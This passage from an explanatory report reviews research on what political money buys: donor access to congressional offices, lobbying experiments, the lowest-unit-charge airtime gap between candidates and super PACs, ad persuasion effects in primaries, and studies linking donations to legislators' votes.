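Some of the difference in results may come from what each experiment measured. Chin and colleagues tested whether a request got a meeting, and Kalla and Broockman did not find a clear effect on that either. They found an effect on the seniority of the person who attended. The experiments also tested different kinds of donors. A PAC is an organization with a lobbying agenda, while the CREDO members were local residents who had also donated. If offices put constituents first, as the staffers did in 1996, donating may help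 most when the donor is also a constituent.

The staffers in the simulation also knew that researchers were watching, so any aide who would otherwise give donors priority had good reason not to. The schedulers who received CREDO's emails did not know they were in an experiment.

A larger survey experiment matched the earlier result. In *More than Mere Access*, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2022) gave 436 congressional staffers a description of someone making a request, and varied who the person was, what they wanted and what evidence they offered. Staffers were no more likely to grant a meeting to a donor or a lobbyist than to a constituent. They were more likely to use information and to recommend action when the information came from a think tank that shared their ideology. They also tended to believe that information from such a think tank represented their constituents' opinions.

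The two studies that asked staffers what they would do found no advantage for donors, while the one that observed what offices did found a sizable advantage. Observed behavior deserves more weight here because staffers may be embarrassed to admit favoring donors. But the positive finding rests on only 19 offices that offered a meeting with someone senior, and repeating the experiment with another group could easily show a much smaller advantage.

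### What a meeting achieves

CREDO wanted cosponsors, but the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether the meetings produced any. Only nine legislators cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions among offices that were told about donors and offices that were not. Several of the nine were from offices that had never answered the email. The House never voted on the bill.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) tested more directly whether lobbyists change legislators' positions. It reports four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In each, the lobbyist gave randomly chosen legislators policy information about real proposals that mattered to the lobbyist's cause or employer.

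| Experiment | Who lobbied, and how | Measure of support | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern state, 2016 | Citizen advocate, in person | Cosponsoring veterans' bills | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Northern state, 2016 | College's lobbyist, by email | Tweeting support for education funding | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Northern state, 2017 | Same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting support for education funding | 3.4% | 2.4% |
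| Northern state, 2018 | Trade association president, by email | Tweeting support for student aid | 0% | 0% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and none favored the lobbyist. In the first experiment, which is the most informative, the advocate was a disabled veteran who had worked as an intern in the legislature. He met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. After adjusting for differences among the bills, the researchers estimated that his briefings lowered support by 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That rules out a large gain in support but not a small one.

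The three email experiments are weaker evidence. In two of them, the lobbyist asked every legislator to tweet, and only the research sheet varied. These two tested the value of the information, so they could not show the effect of contact with a lobbyist. In the third, no legislator tweeted, whether or not they had received an email.

A legislative staffer delivered the same veterans' briefings to other legislators, who supported the bills 26.7 percent of the time. Camp and colleagues concluded that legislators trust information from nonpartisan staff more than information from lobbyists. But by chance, the staffer's briefings had covered two popular bills unusually often. Adjusted for this, the gain was only 4 points and not statistically significant. Better support for their conclusion comes from an experiment that Zelizer ran with the same staffer a year earlier, in which briefings raised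 cosponsorship by about 5 points.

Other experiments suggest that the effect of lobbying depends on who makes the appeal and where. Camp and colleagues describe one by Yan in which a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill, though calls from constituents may have helped. In another, Grose and colleagues found that lobbying a legislator's aide made the legislator more likely to publicly support a budget item when the lobbyist took the aide out to dinner, but not when the lobbyist made the same appeal in the capitol building. If that result holds up, a relationship may help a lobbyist more than a half-hour appointment.

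All four experiments by Camp and colleagues began after legislators had drafted the bills, and nobody involved offered or mentioned a donation. They therefore do not test whether a donor with access can change a bill's wording, which is where Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to have the most influence. Lobbyists seem to be bad at the separate task of persuading many legislators to support a finished bill. *Lobbying and Democracy*, an October 2025 working paper that models votes in Congress without an experiment, also estimates only modest effects.

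Regular contact might also change what an office believes about its district. Hertel-Fernandez, Mildenberger and Stokes surveyed senior congressional staffers and found that they systematically misjudged their constituents' opinions. Those who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information misjudged them more. The groups may have caused these errors, or staffers who already held mistaken beliefs about their constituents may have chosen to listen to those groups. Either way, an aide who misreads the district can give bad advice even if no single meeting changes the aide's mind.

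### Donors to super PACs

No known experiment has tested whether super PAC donors get more meetings with legislators than other people do. The closest work is about whether political money looks corrupt, rather than how legislators' offices treat the people who provide it. In *Campaign Contributions, Independent Expenditures, and the Appearance of Corruption*, DeBell and Iyengar used survey experiments to test the assumptions behind the Supreme Court's rulings. They found that independent expenditures were more likely than direct contributions to look corrupt, and that contributions well below the legal limit could look corrupt too.

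Kalla and Broockman think their finding extends to outside money. They told the Sunlight Foundation that the finding should surprise Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote in *Citizens United* that there was "only scant evidence that independent expenditures even ingratiate." They argued that offices had favored people who gave to campaigns in general, and that money can affect elections no matter who spends it. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, they added that if ordinary donors can get extra access, big donors must get far more.

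That may be true, but the experiment does not show it. A scheduler who reads "local campaign donors" will probably think of people who give to candidates. The experiment also compared known donors with people whose giving was unknown to the office, so it cannot show how access grows with the size of a gift. A few hundred dollars might bring most of the access that millions would. Or a member who would send a legislative director to meet a $500 donor might set aside an afternoon for someone who could spend $10 million on the next primary.

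The same design would be hard to use with the largest super PAC donors, because it depends on the office not knowing who gives until the email arrives. Many of these donors are already famous or appear by name in FEC reports. There are also too few of them for a researcher to easily find a dozen in each of 191 districts.

The best evidence therefore supports only the limited claim that people can get a meeting with someone more senior at a friendly local office if the office knows they make capped donations to campaigns. Super PAC donors can get the same benefit, because they can make capped donations too. But each of them is a constituent of only one House member, and Chin and colleagues found that staffers favored constituents. A cause can therefore request constituent meetings with more House members if its donors live in many districts than if they cluster around a few cities.

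An office also has to know who its donors are and what they want. In 2026, some donors marked their gifts as coming from AI safety supporters, which told campaigns both things. CREDO's emails to the 64 offices also conveyed both by mentioning donors and naming a bill. But CREDO told every office in the experiment about the bill, so the experiment measured only the effect of mentioning donors.

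## What a dollar buys when candidates spend it and when outside groups do

Campaign fundraisers often tell donors that a dollar given to a candidate is worth several dollars of outside money. If they are right, super PACs are an inefficient way to win elections, and people who give $3,500 have more say over who wins than the spending totals suggest. Candidates pay less for airtime, and economists have measured that difference. Candidates also decide what their ads say, can spend money on staff and organizing, and may lose less to consultants' fees, but these advantages are much harder to quantify. Outside groups, however, can attack an opponent without the favored candidate taking the blame.

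### The price of airtime

For 45 days before a primary and 60 days before a general election, broadcasters must sell time to candidates at the "lowest unit charge," the lowest price they charge any advertiser for comparable time. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the rule in *Brown v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026). A candidate who buys a few spots gets the same price as a car dealer who advertises all year. Super PACs, trade associations and other outside groups do not get that price, as Marketplace's *How much did that political ad cost* (2023) explained. The Brennan Center (2018), a law and policy institute, called the rule in effect a "Super PAC Tax."

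Outside groups have to negotiate ad prices with stations, which can charge whatever they think a group will pay. Using price records that stations filed during the 2012 presidential election, Moshary found in *Price discrimination in political advertising* (2020) that outside groups paid 32 percent more than campaigns on average. At that markup, a group's dollar buys what a candidate could buy for 76 cents. (Moshary gives 68 cents, apparently by subtracting 32 from 100 instead of dividing 100 by 1.32.) An earlier version, *Price Discrimination across PACs and the Consequences of Political Advertising Regulation* (2015), put the average markup at 40 percent, with 35 percent for Republican groups and 46 percent for Democratic ones.

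Single purchases vary much more than these averages. In September 2012 a conservative group paid a Las Vegas station $350 a spot to oppose Steven Horsford, a Democrat running for the House, while Horsford's campaign paid $175 a spot around the same time. But that month a Cleveland station charged both presidential campaigns and a super PAC the same $475 for a spot on its noon news, according to TVNewsCheck's *Super PACs Pay Up To 4x More For TV Spots*. Outside groups pay more than candidates when many advertisers want the same airtime. The cheapest airtime can also be a worse placement, as when the Obama campaign paid a lowest unit rate of $400 for a low-priority newscast spot.

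The discount covers broadcast television and radio, so it does nothing for a campaign that relies on mail, canvassing or digital ads. Almost half of a typical congressional campaign's budget goes to television, according to an estimate that Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, cite. Suppose a candidate spends 45 cents of each dollar on discounted airtime and the rest on things that cost everyone the same. To buy the same mix, an outside group that pays 32 percent more for airtime needs:

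0.45 × $1.32 + 0.55 × $1 = $1.14

If the outside group pays double for airtime, as in Las Vegas, it needs $1.45 to match a candidate's dollar. If it pays four times as much for every spot, it still needs only $2.35. Higher airtime prices alone therefore can't make a candidate's dollar worth several dollars of outside money.

In March 2026, staff at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) issued guidance that extended the low rate to coordinated party ads and also covered some joint fundraising committees. Four Democratic candidates sued, and the Fourth Circuit struck down the guidance on August 25. Ten days later, in *National Republican Congressional Committee v. Brown* (2026), the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold because the appeals court had probably lacked jurisdiction. The justices did not decide whether the FCC staff had read the law correctly. They later blocked another Fourth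 Circuit order that would have required the full commission to review the guidance.

Super PACs were not among the four kinds of buyers entitled to the low rate after the September ruling, according to the law firm Lerman Senter's *Lowest Unit Charge Applies to Political Parties and Committees* (2026). But the Federal Election Commission now lets super PACs join joint fundraising committees with candidates, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Giving Super PACs Unlawful Discounts on Political Advertising Hurts Our Democracy* (2026). If such a committee qualifies for the discount, it could use the super PAC's money to buy candidate ads at the candidate's price. The Campaign Legal Center filed briefs against the guidance and has an interest in emphasizing the danger, but if broadcasters had to accept the arrangement, the price gap would disappear for those ads.

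### How much advertising and contact move votes

The value of cheaper airtime depends on whether advertising changes votes. Kalla and Broockman, who also ran the CREDO meeting experiment, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017). The experiments typically compared the choices of voters whom a campaign had contacted at random with those of voters it had not contacted. In general elections, the average effect of mail, phone calls and canvassing was zero. Their best guess for television and online ads was also zero, though they had much less evidence on these.

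Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain this result. By Election Day, most voters know which party they prefer and have heard as much about the candidates as they want to. Opponents' ads cannot easily explain the result, because opponents did not know which voters the campaign had contacted. Contacting voters months earlier did change some minds, but the effect faded before the election. The main exception came when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side worked hard to find voters who would object to those positions.

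Kalla and Broockman found meaningful effects in primaries and ballot measure campaigns, where voters have no party label to go by. Many of the 2026 contests over AI policy were primaries, so the estimate of zero effect in general elections doesn't mean the money was wasted.

Experiments with video ads also find small effects. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 presidential race in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. Each week, some participants watched campaign ads and others watched an ad for car insurance. The average campaign ad moved opinions of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with ads that received more than 1.1 million impressions,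 and again found only a small effect on how precincts voted.

Hewitt and colleagues had a much larger archive from Swayable, a company that tests ads for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns. It covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. The average ad moved vote choice by 2.3 percentage points in the 2018 midterms. In 2020, it moved vote choice by 1.2 points in congressional and other lower-level races and by 0.8 points in the presidential race. The surveys measured these effects just after people watched an ad. The researchers expect much smaller effects on people at home, who may ignore the ad or forget it by Election Day.

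Election results provide a more realistic measure. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) covers races from 2000 to 2018. It compares neighboring counties in the same state that belong to different television markets. Such counties are usually similar, but their residents see different numbers of ads, so if their votes change differently, the ads are probably the reason. The ranges below come from this comparison and from a second one that used all counties.

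| Office | Gain in vote share from a 100-ad lead (percentage points) | Advertising cost per vote |
|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | $365 |
| U.S. Senate | 0.04–0.06 | $200 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | $125 |
| U.S. House | 0.08–0.09 | Not estimated |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | Not estimated |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | Not estimated |

Ads have a larger effect in races where voters know less. In one set of surveys, 47 percent of respondents could not say how liberal or conservative the House candidates were, even in general elections. Sides and colleagues found that ads mostly changed the minds of people who were voting anyway, with little sign that they worked by getting more of one party's supporters to vote.

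These results are compatible with Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero effect. Most of their experiments tested mail, calls or canvassing, and almost no experiment could detect an effect of less than a tenth of a point per 100 ads, though an effect that small can add up over thousands of ads.

All the figures in the table are for general elections. Ads should have a larger effect in a House primary, where the candidates belong to the same party and are often unknown to voters. The 2016 experiments do not support this, since ads from the primary season changed opinions slightly less than general election ads did. But that difference was not statistically significant, and most people already had opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton.

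### Message, staff and fees

Candidates can appear in their own ads and make sure the ads match what they say on the trail, while outside groups have to guess what would help. If this mattered a great deal, outside groups' ads should work noticeably worse. In the 2016 experiments, they were about as good as campaigns' ads at changing opinions of the candidates. They moved vote choice by about 2 percentage points less, according to a table reprinted in the article's *Errata*, but the margin of error was larger than that. The experiments therefore provide no firm evidence that candidates' ads work better, though they can't rule out a sizable advantage.

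A rich outside group may also be better at choosing its message. Hewitt and colleagues found that an ad's effect often differed from the average by about 50 percent, and that neither academic theories nor consultants' rules of thumb reliably predicted which ads would work best. Testing ads on survey respondents helps. In their simulations, a campaign with a media budget of $500,000 to $5 million did best by spending about 10 to 13 percent of it on producing and testing ads. Both candidates and outside groups hired Swayable to test ads, but whoever buys the most airtime gains the most from finding a better ad.

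The strongest argument that a candidate's dollar is worth much more than an outside group's is that only the campaign can pay for its own operations. A super PAC would be making an illegal contribution if it paid for the candidate's manager, her travel or the lawyer who checks her ballot petitions. Without these things she may not be a serious candidate, and outside advertising can't make up for that.

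Organizing voters is less exclusive to candidates. Kalla and Broockman (2017) ran canvassing experiments with Working America, an outside organization. The group tested its message early in the race to find which voters it could persuade, then concentrated on them. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* reports that in one state this brought in 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than conventional targeting would have. Few House candidates could afford the preliminary experiments.

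Fees probably favor candidates over outside groups, but it is unclear by how much. Firms that buy airtime for political clients charge outside groups a higher markup than they charge campaigns, according to PoliSciData's *High Political Ad Prices May Help Extremists*, a summary of research by Gregory Martin and Zachary Peskowitz. These firms also charge inexperienced candidates more than experienced ones, so a first-time candidate in a primary may lose some of this advantage.

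### Early money

A campaign's first donations pay for the staff who raise the rest. Suppose 29 donors give a candidate $3,500 each in the first month, and she uses the roughly $100,000 to hire fundraisers who bring in an extra $300,000 before the primary, or three dollars for each one she spent. A super PAC cannot make that investment for her. If she already has $2 million and a full staff, another $100,000 in donations mostly buys more advertising, and its only remaining advantage over outside money is the difference in ad prices and fees.

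In the 2017 article *Professional Networks, Early Fundraising, and Electoral Success*, the political scientist Adam Bonica found that early fundraising strongly predicted who won congressional primaries, and that lawyers had a large head start because they could ask well-paid colleagues for donations. Part of the link between early money and winning must come from donors backing candidates who already look strong. The lawyers' head start is more telling because it suggests that a candidate with a network of well-off professionals can get past the early stage of a race more easily than an equally good candidate without one.

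Before a primary, candidates have a right to the lowest unit charge, a discount on television time, only in the last 45 days. A candidate who buys time in the winter for a June primary has no right to it, so early donations buy discounted time only if the campaign saves them.

### Attacks by outside groups

Negative ads can backfire on the candidate who runs them. In *Attacks without Consequence?*, published in 2015, Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky used survey experiments to test whether a candidate does better when someone else makes the attack. Candidates benefited, especially when the attacker was an outside group rather than a party. This was most likely because many voters did not connect the candidate with the group's ad.

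This could cancel out the price gap. Suppose an attack ad takes 10 votes from the opponent each time it airs. If the candidate runs it, she also loses 3 votes from people who dislike the attack, for a net gain of 7. If an unfamiliar group runs it and nobody blames her, she gains the full 10. The group's ad is then 43 percent more effective, which more than offsets the 32 percent higher price of airing it.

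In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors*, also from 2015, Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that attack ads by unknown groups worked better than candidates' ads. Telling people about the group's donors reduced this advantage and could eliminate it. If disclosure eliminated the advantage in the example above, the group's ad would again be worth 7 votes, and the group would again need $1.32 to match each of the candidate's dollars.

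Viewers rarely get this information from the ad. Federal law requires the ad to name the group that paid for it, but not the people who fund the group. The candidate the ad targets has to spend money telling voters who the donors are, or hope that journalists report it. If the super PAC got its money from a nonprofit that keeps its donors private, journalists may have nothing to report.

### A million dollars in a House primary

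Suppose two candidates are competing for 60,000 votes in a House primary. One side spends an extra $1 million on broadcast ads in the last 45 days, and the other side does not respond. If a candidate pays $1,000 a spot in a large market and an outside group pays $1,320, the money buys 1,000 spots for the candidate or 758 for the group. These prices are realistic but may be low for 2026, since Moshary's earlier paper found an average of $1,260 a spot across campaigns and groups in 2012.

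The cautious estimate assumes that 100 ads add 0.084 percentage points, the figure from neighboring counties for House general elections. At that rate, the candidate's 1,000 spots add 0.84 points, or about 500 votes. The more generous estimate assumes that primary voters are as easy to persuade as voters in races for state treasurer, where 100 ads add about 0.35 points. The last row of the table combines the cautious effect with the Las Vegas prices of $175 and $350.

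| Assumptions | Votes if the candidate spends $1 million | Votes if an outside group spends $1 million | Outside dollars needed to match one candidate dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-market prices, House effect | 500 | 380 | $1.32 |
| Large-market prices, treasurer effect | 2,100 | 1,600 | $1.32 |
| Las Vegas prices, House effect | 2,900 | 1,400 | $2.00 |

The opponent loses each vote the candidate gains, so the margin changes by twice as much. Combining the Las Vegas prices with the treasurer effect would give the candidate 12,000 votes, a gain of 20 percentage points, which is not believable. The effect per ad would probably fall long before the gain got that large. The estimate in the Las Vegas row may already be too high, because those spots ran on a daytime talk show and may have reached fewer voters than an average ad.

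In the first row, the candidate pays about $2,000 per vote, ten times the Senate figure. A television ad persuades a small share of the people who see it, but only a few of them vote in any one House primary. In New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores ran, a broadcast ad reaches viewers across the metropolitan area. Campaigns in such districts have good reason to spend more of their money on mail and digital ads, for which candidates have no legal right to a discount.

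The number of votes a dollar buys depends most on how much an ad affects primary voters. Using the figure for treasurer races instead of the one for House races quadruples the number of votes, whoever spends the money. Spot prices vary even more, but cheaper spots usually reach fewer people, and a campaign can look up prices before it buys. If the candidate spends the dollar instead of an outside group, it buys only a third more votes in a large market and twice as many in Las Vegas.

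The exchange rate also depends on how well a group's ads work compared with the candidate's. If the group's attack ads are 32 percent more effective, the first two rows become equal. If the group picks a poor message and its ads are half as effective, it needs $2.64 to match each candidate dollar. Fundraisers' claim that it takes several outside dollars to match one candidate dollar is plausible for a new candidate who can't yet pay a staff. For a well-funded campaign buying its last week of television, the evidence supports a figure closer to $1.30, and perhaps less if the outside money pays for attacks.

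All of these estimates assume that the other side does nothing, but usually it responds. Cox (2024), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Campaign Finance Deregulation on US Elections*, modeled congressional races in which candidates and groups react to one another, and found that super PACs helped Republicans on average but that competition reduced their overall effect. A large sum should therefore have the most effect in a primary where the opponent can't afford to respond and no outside group is willing to spend on the opponent's behalf.

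## Studies linking donors to legislators' votes

Legislators who take money from an industry tend to vote with it, but donors usually fund people who already agree with them. Suppose an industry gives $5,000 to each of 100 House members who would vote its way regardless, and nothing to 100 members who never would. The donations would match the votes perfectly even though they changed none of them. Timing can also mislead, because a group may give after a vote to thank a member for it. And a member from a sugar-growing district will probably vote for sugar subsidies and take the sugar industry's money, but might vote the same way without it.

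Donations can therefore predict votes very well without influencing them. Lalisse (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting*, predicted votes in Congress with more than 90 percent accuracy from donation records and the text of bills. The interests funding a member's campaign helped predict votes independently of party, but they would do so even if donors only gave to legislators who already agreed with them. To test whether donations change votes, researchers have followed the same legislators over time, compared narrow winners with narrow losers, and studied what happens when a legislator loses a committee seat or a donor dies.

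### Votes on the floor

Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 articles on PAC contributions and votes in Congress. In about one out of four tests, contributions had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, which would happen by chance in only about one test in 40. In the rest, the effect was not significant or appeared to go in the opposite direction. But most of the studies did not fully account for donors' tendency to give to legislators who already agree with them, which could also produce the significant results.

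Their own analysis of Chamber of Commerce scores shows how much this matters. The scores measure how often House members sided with the business group on 12 to 20 bills in each Congress. The researchers compared the scores with members' PAC money several times, controlling for different factors each time. The table converts their basic estimates into points out of 100.

| What the comparison accounts for | $60,000 more from corporate PACs | $50,000 more from labor PACs |
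|---|---|---|
| Member's party and how the district votes | +1.9 points | −5.7 points |
| Member's party and all lasting traits of the district | +0.4 | −2.2 |
| All lasting traits of the member | +0.1 | −0.7 |

The last row compares members with themselves in other years, and neither of its figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. Members whose corporate donations rose kept voting much as they had before. The test could miss some influence, however, because an average over a dozen major bills could hide a changed vote on one obscure provision, and a member who gave in to a threat might have received no money.

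Studies of narrower votes disagree. Ansolabehere and colleagues list two that also compared members with themselves. Stratmann found an effect in all six tests on banking votes, while Bronars and Lott found one in only five of 50 tests on a variety of issues. *Campaign Contributions and Roll-Call Voting in the U.S. House of Representatives* (Grier, Grier and Mkrtchian, 2023) examines two House votes on amendments against sugar subsidies. When a member's contributions from the sugar industry rose or fell between the votes, so did the member's likelihood of supporting the industry. This method accounts for a member's lasting sympathy for sugar growers, but a member who came to support the subsidies for other reasons might have attracted more sugar money as a result. Still, an effect is most plausible for sugar subsidies and bank rules, because they are worth a great deal to a few companies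 and cost each voter little.

### What a company gains when its candidate wins

If legislators reward their donors, a company should become more valuable when a candidate it funded wins. Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch tested this with stock prices in *Quid Pro Quo? Corporate Returns to Campaign Contributions* (2020). Successful companies are better at backing winners, so the researchers focused on very close elections, where luck largely decides who wins. Their data covered nearly 3,000 companies and 19,000 elections for Congress, governor and state legislatures.

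In an early version of the study, reported in Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), a company's stock price rose by 0.05 percent when a candidate it had donated to won, which could easily have been chance. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Fowler and his colleagues wrote that they could rule out any gain above 0.3 percent of a company's value. They got similar results for large and small companies, and for elections before and after *Citizens United*.

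Those results make it unlikely that companies routinely get enormous favors from the candidates they fund, but donating could still be a good investment. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave only $3,750 per election cycle across all its candidates, while a 0.3 percent gain in its value would be $3 million. The study also tracked capped money from corporate PACs, so the comparison with the years after *Citizens United* is little evidence of what a $10 million gift to a super PAC would bring.

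Looking only at close elections also leaves out the committee chairs who win easily and may have the most to offer. The researchers partly addressed this with betting odds from 119 Senate races, and again found no effect, but those races were uncertain too. A company that backed the loser can also donate to the winner soon afterward. If a few thousand dollars buys access at any time, the company loses little by having backed the wrong candidate, and investors have no reason to mark down its stock.

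*Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) estimated a much larger effect, using close special elections to Congress. Companies that had backed the winners gained 1.7 to 6.8 percent in value relative to companies that had backed the losers. Even 1.7 percent is more than five times the largest effect that Fowler and his colleagues consider possible. Less unrelated political news moves stock prices around special elections, which is an advantage, but these elections are rare. Fowler's larger study therefore deserves more weight as a guide to the typical donation.

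### Committee seats and amendments

Business donors behave as though committee seats are worth paying for. When a party loses many seats in Congress, some of its remaining members have to leave their committees. Powell and Grimmer (2014) used these forced departures in *Money in Exile* to study what donors cared about. Industries regulated by the committee cut their donations to the members who left and gave to the new members from the other party. Partisan donors gave more to the departing members, apparently to help them win reelection. A business that donated because it agreed with a member would have had little reason to switch parties.

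Fouirnaies and Hall found a similar pattern in state legislatures from 1988 to 2014. Joining a committee brought a legislator about 25 percent more money from the industries it oversaw. The increase was largest in insurance, which states regulate, and absent in defense, which is mostly a federal matter. Business groups were more interested in the rules committee, which controls how bills reach the floor, than in the main budget committees. Legislators who gained the power to assign committee seats also received substantially more money. In states that adopted term limits, groups stopped courting these legislators but continued to court committee members, which suggests that a relationship with a leader takes longer to produce benefits.

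These patterns show what donors expect, but donors can be wrong. Fowler and his colleagues suggested that executives might keep donating company money even when the company gets almost nothing in return. But executives who donated only to suit their own politics would be unlikely to switch their donations to the other party when a committee seat changed parties.

Amy McKay looked for what the money brought. McKay (2019), in *Buying Amendments?*, collected the written comments that nearly 900 interest groups sent to the Senate Finance Committee in 2009, when it was drafting what became the Affordable Care Act. Matching these requests to the text of senators' amendments let her see which senator had offered what a group asked for. The University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*, which summarizes her later book, gives the main figures:

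- A group's predicted chance of getting an amendment it wanted was 7 percent if it had not contributed and 26 percent if it had.
- Groups that gave to committee members got 41 percent of what they wanted in the chairman's first draft, compared with 22 percent for groups that did not give.
- Hosting a fundraiser for a senator raised the odds that the senator would offer something the group had requested by a factor of at least 3.5.

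The connection between donations and legislators' actions was stronger for committee amendments than for public votes and floor debate, and when legislators had no firm preference. The donations were capped, and some came from lobbyists personally. According to *What do campaign contributions buy?*, health care lobbyists were especially likely to give to members of the committees drafting the law while they were drafting it.

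McKay's evidence most closely matches Hall and Deardorff's theory that lobbyists help allies with the details of bills, but it cannot establish that the donations caused the amendments. Groups may have given to senators who already liked their ideas, and groups that host fundraisers probably also have better lobbyists. However, she found that lobbyists who gave were more successful than others who lobbied the same people at the same time. Most of the amendments never made it into the law, so some senators may have offered proposals they expected to fail in order to please donors.

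### Prominent donors

A few individuals give to so many candidates that researchers can study what happens when one of these donors dies. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) identified the top 1,000 donors in each election cycle from 2008 to 2018 and found 278 deaths among them. A donor's death is unrelated to whether a candidate is about to win or change positions, so studying these deaths avoids most of the usual problems in linking donations to votes.

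Losing a top donor lowered a House candidate's chance of winning later elections by about 2.8 percentage points. Members who won voted with their party more often and sponsored bills on a narrower range of subjects. While the donor was alive, about half of the legislators sponsored bills with provisions relevant to a company the donor owned. About three-quarters of those legislators stopped after the donor died, but this overstates the effect of the death, since some of them would have moved on to other subjects anyway.

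The size of the donor's direct gifts did not explain these effects. The effects were larger for prominent donors, whose deaths also changed how much other donors gave and how much outside groups spent. Battaglini and colleagues think a modest public donation is often a sign of a relationship that brings a candidate much more, including introductions and money not recorded under the donor's name. If so, researchers who compare capped donations with super PAC money may be comparing two kinds of support from the same person. A legislator who gets $7,000 from a billionaire knows that the billionaire can also fund a super PAC.

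### Ordinary donors and voters

Most people who make capped donations have no such network, but donors as a group are richer, older, whiter and more often male than other Americans, according to research cited in *Out-of-District Contributors and Representation in the US House* (Canes-Wrone and Miller, 2022). Five percent of zip codes supply more than two-thirds of itemized donations. The median House incumbent got 42 percent of individual donations from outside the district in 1990 and 72 percent in 2010.

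These donors mostly give to people they agree with. Barber, Thrower and Canes-Wrone (2016) surveyed more than 2,800 donors and found that donors were more likely to fund senators who voted the way the donors wanted. Donors also favored legislators on committees important to their own professions, so an individual's capped donation can have a business motive too. Donors who lived in a senator's state gave about $350 more on average than donors from elsewhere.

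Senators' positions are much closer to their donors' views than to their voters'. For a 2016 article, Michael Barber mailed 20,500 letters to people who had given to Senate campaigns in 2012, asking about their politics. *New study shows how donors distort democracy*, from the advocacy group Demos, reported that senators' positions matched their donors' almost perfectly, matched those of their own party's supporters less well, and did not match those of their constituents as a whole. Demos took this as evidence that donors distort representation, but the same match would appear if donors looked around the country for senators they liked.

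Barber's use of a single scale from liberal to conservative is also open to question. David Broockman has argued that such scales measure how consistently someone sides with one party. A voter who wants to ban all abortions and nationalize the banks would land in the middle, next to someone with moderate views on both. Donors tend to be consistent, so they can look more extreme than voters whose individual opinions are just as far from the center.

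Brandice Canes-Wrone and Nathan Gibson avoided both problems in their 2019 studies of the Senate by asking what donors nationwide thought about particular bills. The national pool of donors did not choose a particular senator, as that senator's own donors may have. Canes-Wrone and Miller then did the same for the House, using large surveys from 2006 to 2016 that asked people how they would vote on bills before Congress. On the 2011 trade agreement with South Korea, for example, only 35 percent of Republican donors took the side that most Democrats took, compared with 65 percent of people in Republican Virginia Foxx's North Carolina district.

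In 31 percent of cases, most of the party's donors disagreed with most of the member's district. Members voted with the donors in 81 percent of those cases. Much of this must be party loyalty, because a Republican who votes with other Republicans will usually please Republican donors. When the party's own voters in the district also opposed the donors, members sided with the donors 66 percent of the time.

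Canes-Wrone and Miller then accounted for party and several other influences. A 10-point rise in donors' support for a position made a member 8 points more likely to vote for it, while a 10-point rise in the district's support added 4.5 points. Members who relied more on money from outside the district followed national donors more closely, as did members in safe seats. The 8-point effect of donor support rose to 17 points in a district that leaned 20 points toward the member's party and fell to 6 in an evenly divided district.

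The members who least need campaign money listen most to donors. One explanation is that parties expect safe members to raise money for colleagues. In 2020 House Democrats asked ordinary members for $275,000 each and the chair of the Small Business Committee for $600,000, and congressional staffers told Canes-Wrone and Miller that members who fell short risked missing out on good committee seats. Another is that a safe member can annoy some voters with little risk of losing the seat.

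This is the best evidence that capped donors influence votes, though activists or party leaders could be influencing both donors and legislators. The researchers checked for both possibilities and got the same result. They also found no significant difference in influence between people who gave $100 or less and people who gave $1,000 or more, so there is no sign in the study that members listen more to donors near the cap. Donors as a group seem to have influence on subjects where their opinions are well known, such as taxes and abortion. A few hundred donors who care about an issue that other donors ignore would have to get legislators' attention in some other way.

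### The affluent and everyone else

The best-known study of unequal influence is about income rather than donations. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page checked whether the government adopted each of 1,779 policy changes within four years of pollsters asking about it between 1981 and 2002. They compared the results with the views of middle-income people, people at the 90th income percentile, and major interest groups. Middle-income opinion predicted policy by itself, but it had almost no effect once they accounted for the other two groups. The government adopted about 18 percent of changes that one in five affluent people favored, and about 45 percent of those that four in five favored.

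Critics doubted that the data could separate the influence of affluent people from that of middle-income people, since the two groups agree so often. *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of both groups took the same side about 90 percent of the time. On the 185 proposals where they split, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and middle-income people 47 percent. Omar Bashir pointed out that Gilens and Page's model explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes. Peter Enns argued that both groups mostly preferred the same proposals over others, so policy that followed the affluent would usually suit middle-income people too.

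Gilens and Page replied that counting majorities gives a 51 to 49 split the same weight as an 80 to 20 split, and that the affluent have a clear advantage when their opinions differ widely from those of other citizens. They also argued that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no influence. That is a fair point about power, but the critics are right that ordinary citizens get the policies they want more often than the main result implies.

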